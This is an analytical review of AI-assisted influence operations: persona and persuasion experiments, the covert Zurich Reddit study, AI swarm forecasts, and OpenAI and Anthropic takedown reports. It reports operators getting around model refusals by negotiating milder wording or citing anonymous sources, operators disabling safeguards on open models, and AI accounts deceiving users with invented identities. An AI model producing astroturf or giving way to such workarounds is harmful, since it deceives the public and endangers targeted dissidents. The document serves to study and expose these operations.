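Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could write consistently as invented people. These models run on a user's own hardware, so no AI company can see what the user is doing or cut off access. Olejnik tested four models with eight personas, which ranged from far left to far right and varied in tone, such as sarcastic or motivational.

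Each model replied as each persona in 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The models answered the original post in one round and a comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other. They produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

A language model then scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model's median score was between 4.1 and 4.3, and the persona affected the score more than the model did. Sarcastic and condescending personas were the least convincing once the scoring model could see the discussion. Arguing also made the far-left and far-right personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to original posts counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to counter-arguments.

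No people rated the replies. One of the four models that wrote them also scored them, so the scores may be too high. Olejnik did not measure persuasion. Because each reply stood alone, the experiment showed that the personas were consistent across subjects, but not whether they would stay consistent over time. Followers of Jenn Abrams, an American persona invented by the Internet Research Agency, could compare her latest opinion with what she had written months before.

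### Holding a conversation

Software can argue with thousands of people at once, where an employee could manage only a few. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human opponents in 600 short online debates involving 900 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side on a topic such as school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

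GPT-4 did best when it had these personal details. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were then 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such details. Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 64 per cent, so when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. The 81 per cent figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. Without the personal details, GPT-4 did not reliably differ from a human.

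The study supported the fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each reader, but a correction in September 2026 weakened that evidence. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recalculated the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details. If the details made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent. GPT-4 with personal details still beat the human debaters, but the details may not have been the reason.

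A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also found that personal details added little. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average.

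Conversation made a bigger difference. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, while a conversation with it moved them by about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but their claims were then less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it argued in other ways. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more convincing. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that a second large study, published in Nature, also found that models persuaded people with large amounts of information, not with tailored arguments.

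Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small, freely available model to choose more persuasive replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Together with Olejnik's results, this suggests that a sponsor does not need a leading AI company's product. Today's best models are far more capable than any in the study, but their persuasiveness may not have grown as much. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size.

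Two further experiments are relevant to what a hidden sponsor could gain from such conversations. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a test of GPT-4 on 1,968 people. If the finding in its title holds generally, models will be better at weakening opponents' views than at strengthening supporters'. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs. GPT-4o reduced belief whether or not people recognised it as an AI. In Salvi's debates too, about three quarters of GPT-4's opponents realised they were debating an AI, and GPT-4 still did at least as well as a human.

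A sponsor may therefore not need to pose as a person to win an argument. But many personas also claim personal experience, and none of these experiments measured the effect of made-up experiences.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts with invented lives on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that had almost four million users. The accounts did not disclose that a language model wrote their comments, and the people they engaged had not agreed to take part in a study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the forum's moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

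People on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers' 2025 draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, compares three kinds of AI reply with ordinary users' replies. For one kind, a second model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

| Who or what wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
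|---|---|---|
| Model that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model that also had guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Model trained on earlier successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the replies that used personal details did better than 99 per cent of the forum's users. According to the draft, nobody on the forum raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

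The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers asked the moderators to keep their names private and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to each other and not to bots. Users also raised the question of trust in a discussion of about 1,500 comments.

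A university ethics committee had reviewed the study and, according to the draft, approved it. Retraction Watch later learned that the committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, took a stricter view. She said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants must be told about the risks even when they are low.

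Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. The ethics committee then promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such experiments, Retraction Watch reported. The researchers decided not to publish and told the forum they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

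The researchers were right that they could not test covert persuasion while labelling every comment, but they had other options. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models without deceiving any users. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on Sissela Bok, suggested asking members in advance whether they would accept deceptive research of this general kind. The members would probably have said no, but that does not justify failing to ask them.

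Even apart from the ethics, the results are hard to use. Nobody outside the team can check them because the data has been withdrawn. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because those posts had disappeared from the forum. If the three groups in the table were about the same size, the AI replies received roughly 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. Counting the missing posts as failures would lower the overall success rate to about 7 per cent, still more than double that of ordinary users. The Decoder gives different totals, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent.

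The accounts therefore probably did better than a typical reply, but a typical reply on Reddit may be hasty. The experiment also cannot show why, because the researchers varied the information the model had about the poster but not whether it pretended to be someone. A person who awarded a delta to the "rape victim" may have found the argument convincing or may have deferred to an invented experience. The guesses about the poster made no reliable difference (17 and 18 per cent in the table).

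### Running many accounts together

In *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers simulated whole campaigns, from studying the audience to reviewing the results. Language models played 10,000 "civilians" on an artificial social network, along with 1,000 "operators" who tried to change the civilians' opinions. A software manager reviewed progress and guided the operators. The researchers ran each simulation 13 times with operators and 13 times without, and calculated:

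effect = change in average opinion with operators − change without operators

On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These changes are small given that the network had one operator for every ten civilians and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator.

Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A formula decided how far each simulated civilian's opinion moved. When a civilian saw a relevant post, the software multiplied seven numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and another model's rating of how persuasive the post was. If the researchers had set trust lower, the campaigns would have achieved less.

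The simulation shows that language models can carry out every stage of a coordinated campaign. One completed run included 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. But the simulated network had no moderators, and its civilians could not close the app.

### The swarm forecast

The best-known warning about coordinated AI personas is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), whose 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm can also work across several platforms with little human supervision.

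Their paper combines evidence with predictions, and it describes the harms to democracy as "conditional claims that may materialize".

| Claim in the paper | Status |
|---|---|
| People rated false stories by models as more human-like than ones by humans | Experimental evidence |
| Models have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Experimental evidence |
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented events |
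| A pro-Kremlin network of websites is meant to feed stories to language models | Inference from the sites' design and low traffic |
| One person could direct thousands of personas that adapt in real time | Forecast |
| Swarms could make divided groups believe that most people agree on something | Forecast that depends on how platforms are run |
| Organised doubt about courts and elections could lead people to accept emergency rule | Forecast of an extreme outcome |

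The forecast about false agreement is plausible in principle, because a swarm would mislead people in the same way as one customer's ten kettle reviews. It is uncertain whether software can keep thousands of accounts looking independent on a real platform, where other users and the company may be looking for signs of coordination.

The later paper on Africa, which has the same lead author, is more cautious. It finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues set out four levels of automation there:

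1. People use a model to write or translate posts.
2. People direct a set of AI personas with different identities.
3. AI agents adapt their messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work themselves.

The Zurich researchers checked every comment, so their experiment reached the second level at most. IO Factory reached the third, but only in a simulation. Schroeder and colleagues expect teams of people and models to come before full swarms, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts while models supply volume.

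### Persuading people who have agreed to read

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments had a reason to pay attention, whereas a persona on an ordinary social network first has to get someone to stop scrolling. Hackenburg's participants were paid, and they talked for nine minutes on average, although they could leave after two exchanges. The people on r/ChangeMyView were unpaid, but they had asked strangers to argue with them.

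This makes a large difference to the overall effect:

average change in the audience = share who take part × average change among them

Suppose 100,000 people see a persona's post and 1 per cent of them have a full conversation with the persona. If the conversation moves those 1,000 people by 10 points, the average change across the whole audience is 0.1 points. If 40 per cent of that change lasts a month, 0.04 points remain. A model that was twice as persuasive would double these figures, but so would getting another 1,000 people to talk to it. Nobody knows how many people would hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider perhaps the most important limit on their results.

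Some audiences are already paying attention, though. Shoppers choosing a sunscreen want to read reviews, and a regulator's staff have to deal with public comments. The experiments are a better guide to how language models could influence these audiences than to how they could influence someone scrolling past an argument about immigration.

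## What have investigators caught people doing with language models?

Most of the evidence about real campaigns comes from the companies that sell language models. A social media company usually notices a persona only after it starts posting, but an AI company may see someone plan the campaign, request fifty posts and later write a report for their boss. The AI company's staff can then search the internet for the same text.

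In May 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced for the first time that it had removed influence operations, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 by October 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described nine cases in a 2026 threat report. AI companies report only what they catch on their own services, so nobody knows how typical these cases are.

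### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. The rating depends on how far a campaign's content has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms, but with no sign that real audiences have taken it up |
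| Three | Several communities on several platforms, with some signs of a real audience |
| Four | Mainstream news outlets |
| Five | Prominent people respond to it or repeat it |
| Six | It affects policy or has other serious consequences |

The scale does not measure how many people saw or believed the content, so an operation in Category Four may have reached fewer people than one in Category Three. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in Argentina whose Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles. The same report puts Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlets repeating its content.

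### Campaigns for hire

Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators used Claude to write articles for about 70 invented news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on and shared the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who did not exist. Some articles were real news stories that Claude had rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences.

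In September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination. It concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, and thought that one or more of them might have a stake in the conflict. But only 318 of the network's articles, less than 4 per cent, were about Congo. Anthropic could not identify any clients and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

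A second company sold customers a whole system for running campaigns. The platform mainly targeted Malaysia, and Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. It was disguised as a tool for fighting disinformation. Its operators used Claude to build software that combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also used Claude to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts and rewrite articles for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

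The operators requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which shows whom they wanted to help but not who was paying. They also had Claude produce dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some requests and identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and carried on. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities and rated it Category Two.

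The Argentine campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina and accused by the authorities of leading a cult, and criticised the country's legal system. OpenAI traced different parts of the campaign to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and connected the Pakistani part to a contractor. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They then used it to write comments praising or discussing those articles, and most of the comments appeared under the articles themselves.

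The exception gave the operation its nickname, "Trolling Stone". Rolling Stone Argentina had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru", so the campaign's accounts commented on the magazine's music posts with complaints about its journalism. One confused reader replied "eh????". The Pakistani contractor's instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports.

In Kenya, an operator used Claude to turn prepared talking points into batches of 50 tweets that were supposed to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved, and rated the political campaign Category One because it had not reached any real people. Both the political and the commercial tweets were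 astroturfing, although different laws might apply to each.

### Partisans and exiles

A single operator in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh produced fake news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator used software to request fixed batches from Claude, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. About a hundred batches yielded at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The material was meant for video livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several Bangladeshi channels, but no proof that the party had paid for or directed them.

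This case is probably the clearest example of a model replacing staff. One person ran a production line that needed little supervision once it was set up, whereas the Philippine campaign teams of 2022 hired writers and video editors. But Anthropic could not find out how many people watched the videos.

Another operation used Claude to impersonate an activist in conversations with people who knew him. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political wing. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then reply to his contacts as him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

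The operators analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sorted people there by details such as age, politics and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its public material had spread only through the movement's own outlets and supporting accounts. That rating does not reflect the potential harm to someone in Iran who believed they were confiding in a friend but was writing to a political organisation.

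### Chinese operators and their critics

King and colleagues had found that China's government commenters mostly avoided arguments and posted cheerful distractions. The operators in the 2026 reports were more aggressive, and many of their targets lived abroad.

A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". In October 2025 the user asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

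OpenAI's investigators found posts on several websites that matched the report, including a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". Almost nobody had seen the posts, and the most popular video the investigators found on one YouTube channel had four views.

The reports also described a much larger programme, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. One unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but said that fewer than 150 of those posts, less than 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm these figures, but an employee reporting to a superior would have little reason to understate the results.

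Harassment can succeed without a large audience. One report described how operators announced the death of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service reported on such a campaign in 2023. Other reports claimed that dissidents posted less or gave up entirely because of the pressure. The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of such harassment because the victim may be the most important reader.

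OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two further groups of accounts. OpenAI thought the first group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. ChatGPT refused their requests to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". The second group produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs, and asked for the cartoons to show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

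OpenAI rated this activity Category One. OpenAI has a direct interest in the subject, because it depends on data centres and accounts connected to the campaign falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Its own evidence suggests that the campaign did little to shape American opinion. Many Americans were already worried about electricity prices, and their complaint is not false just because Chinese personas repeated it.

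### Russia's invented experts

Several Russian operations put more effort into creating fake authorities than fake crowds. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 of the articles the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site attributed a report on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. One of the report's real authors was Kate Hooper, so someone may have confused the two.

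The institute's list also included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research organisation. None of them had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The site used the prestige of the people it listed to promote a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad.

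Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and to design logos for Telegram channels, but not to write the site's articles or country reports. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not establish whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

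Another Russian operation relied on "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his supposed photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His name was on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. An article from the same operation proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The ChatGPT user said the proposal was meant to annoy Trump's team. The Facebook pages had little success, but OpenAI rated the operation Category Four because of the news sites.

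OpenAI has reported only one Category Five operation, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). It recruited local people, who apparently did real research in good faith without knowing that they were working for Russians.

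The high rating came from a separate trick in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for Bandera's admirers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

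This is good evidence that a fake request can spread far, but weak evidence about AI's role, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Only a minority of their work with it involved making fake material, such as supposedly leaked documents. They also took credit for events they had not caused, so the Peruvian and Polish news stories are better evidence of what happened than the operators' own account.

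OpenAI saw possible links between this operation and Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly now controls that network. Anthropic separately linked Politology to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station there. The same person also used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to "Russia and its contingent" and to score the station's staff on their articles. If both companies are right, the Internet Research Agency's successors still employ people much as it did, but use software for some of the management.

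### Iran's journalists and the Emirati dossiers

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. NBC News counted at least 21, by four of the invented writers, in Middle East Monitor, a British publication, according to NPR. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

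The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which few people answered. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is useful because the same people ran both efforts with the same model. The articles reached the existing readers of established publications, an audience that the unknown accounts posting the comments did not have. OpenAI thought the operators were probably working for hire, but could not identify them.

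Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder a few years earlier. By contrast, the Pentagon's word-for-word translations in Central Asia had read awkwardly to native speakers.

Anthropic also found three Iranian state-aligned institutions using Claude for planning. They created manuals, persona systems and target lists that would normally take an office full of staff to produce. One user wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread.

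Anthropic attributed another operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and critics of the Emirates' conduct in Sudan's war. The operator used about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation, and had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. It reports in its summary of trends that speakers delivered ghostwritten testimony at a live session, but writes in its description of the case that it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience.

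### What the models did and what people did

| Operation | Main work of the model | What people supplied | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Turning talking points into posts | The message and the accounts | One |
| French agency's news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | The political slant, the sites and the accounts | Two |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts and logos | Copied research and a website | Low Three |
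| Rudnev campaign | Articles, comments and translation | Instructions, Facebook pages and accounts | Low Four |
| Central African radio | Scripts, contracts and staff scores | A radio station and its journalists | Four |
| Iranian journalists | Polishing articles and writing to editors | The invented authors and the choice of outlets | Four for articles |
| Latin American research centre | Reports to superiors | Local researchers and a trick on schools | Five |

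Operators used language models mainly to write, translate and do office work, and some also used them to build software. The models saved them time, and in a few cases let one person do what had recently required a team. But people still chose the targets and the message, and usually arranged how it would reach an audience.

This last task seems to have mattered most. Among the 30 operations it had exposed, OpenAI noticed that those that got content into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition on the Breakout Scale, because publication in a mainstream outlet is enough to put an operation in Category Four. View counts from the Rybar operation offer separate evidence.

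An operator linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57. This is a very small sample and the tweets were worded differently, but which account posted the text probably mattered more than how the operator produced it.

The models' refusals had mixed results. In the Central African Republic case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that might have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so the refusal may have protected those people without stopping the story. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead. Claude also wrote thousands of articles for the French agency and complied when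 the Kenyan operator asked for posts that looked spontaneous. A request to translate or shorten an article is usually harmless, and its purpose may become clear only when an investigator sees where the text appeared.

### What the companies cannot see

Operators who ask ChatGPT to edit reports for their bosses are easier to investigate. More careful operators may never appear in an AI company's report, and some may also run more successful campaigns. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned against "over-indexing" on an early OpenAI report for a similar reason. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and each has a commercial interest in appearing watchful.

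Even a good investigation shows only part of an operation. Anthropic can't follow content once it leaves Claude, so it relies on public evidence and on other companies to learn what happened next. It found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group. Operators also use several companies' products, so when one company's model refuses a request, that company may not know whether a competitor's model fulfilled it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that tried to make videos with other firms' AI tools.

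Open models are even harder to monitor, because operators can run them on their own computers, where AI companies can't see what they do. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open models. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, and learned of it only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the report.

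In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents from open Chinese models. These campaigns had no such connection to an American AI company. Hundreds of the agents opened fake accounts on platforms including Instagram and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages, with very little human involvement. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse.

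The report relies on security researchers and on US officials who spoke anonymously, so outsiders have less to check than in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. If it is accurate, operators have begun to automate every stage of a real campaign, which Olejnik and colleagues had done only in a simulation. Schroeder and colleagues had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working at scale, and these campaigns may not be an exception, because the reporters called them crude. Unless somebody leaks the instructions that operators gave their AI agents or seizes a computer that holds them, investigators have to work from what the accounts do in public, as Keller and colleagues did with South Korea's agents.

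## Do these campaigns change what people believe or buy?

Investigators can count a campaign's posts much more easily than they can tell whether the posts changed anyone's mind. A campaign's effects could show up in any of five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Messages produced | The 8,913 articles on a French agency's invented news sites |
| Reach | People who saw a message or could have seen it | The 150,000 views of one tweet in the Rybar operation |
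| Engagement | Likes, replies, shares and searches | The average of 0.49 likes per tweet in the data on the Pentagon's personas |
| Belief | Opinions, and how sure people are of them | Voters' support for a border wall before and after a campaign |
| Behaviour | Votes, purchases and other actions | The 5,000 or so people who texted "Hillary" to 59925 |

A campaign can do well on one measure and badly on another. Thousands of people texted the number in Douglass Mackey's fake advertisement, but prosecutors did not show that any of them failed to vote.

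Much of the news about growing campaigns is about how much they publish. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russia-linked website, DCWeekly, before and after its operators began using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site doubled its output and its articles stayed about as persuasive. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) also found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. Neither finding shows that more people read the material.

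### Russian tweets and American voters

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared American Twitter users' exposure to a real persona campaign with their political views and voting. In surveys, 1,496 users gave their political views in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and later reported how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and looked for tweets that Twitter had attributed to foreign campaigns.

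Eady and colleagues estimated that tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in the feeds of 32 million Americans, but 1 per cent of the people in their survey accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the 2016 election campaign, the average feed contained about four of the agency's tweets a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the agency's tweets as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

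The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate was that exposure reduced Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

Even the top of that range would probably not have changed the result. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among them is about 0.16 points across the electorate. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. Hillary Clinton needed to win all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. This calculation assumes that the tweets affected only Twitter users and that Twitter users voted at the same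 rate as everyone else.

Eady and colleagues could see which tweets entered someone's feed but not which ones the person read. They did not study Facebook or Instagram, where the agency ran pages such as "Heart of Texas", or the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats. Nobody assigned the tweets at random, so the people who received many of them may have differed from the others in ways the surveys missed.

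Bail and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020. They followed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans on Twitter in late 2017 and found no substantial change in six political attitudes and behaviours among those who had interacted with the agency's accounts. Those people tended to have firm political views already. Eady and colleagues point out that the data covered a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

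There is some evidence on the other side. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the agency's tweets fell by 35 per cent on Russian public holidays, when its staff took time off, and that betting markets gave the Democrats better odds on those days. Americans do not celebrate holidays such as Defender of the Fatherland Day, so the holidays worked as a natural experiment. The method also captures indirect effects, which Eady and colleagues could not measure.

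Betting odds show what traders expect, not how people vote. The study used only seven holidays a year, and its betting data for the 2016 election covered about two years, so a few unrelated events could have produced the pattern. International Women's Day in 2016, for example, was also the day of the Michigan primaries. It also seems unlikely that voters persuaded by the agency would change their minds back whenever its staff had a day off.

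### Comments from invented people

Experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly, because researchers decide who sees what. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle published an experiment in 2021 in which 2,353 participants read astroturfed comments, which appeared to come from ordinary people and took Russia's side on one of three disputed issues. The comments changed some readers' opinions and made readers less certain of their opinions.

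The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning. The only one that worked rebutted the same arguments that participants were about to read, and its benefit had disappeared by a later follow-up. General advice about astroturfing did not protect people. This is discouraging because a teacher or election official can explain in advance how sock puppets work but seldom knows what they will say.

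In an earlier experiment by Cho and colleagues (2011), people who visited global warming websites modelled on industry front groups became less certain about the causes of warming than people who visited sites modelled on genuine grassroots groups. Creating doubt may be enough for a sponsor who wants to delay a new law.

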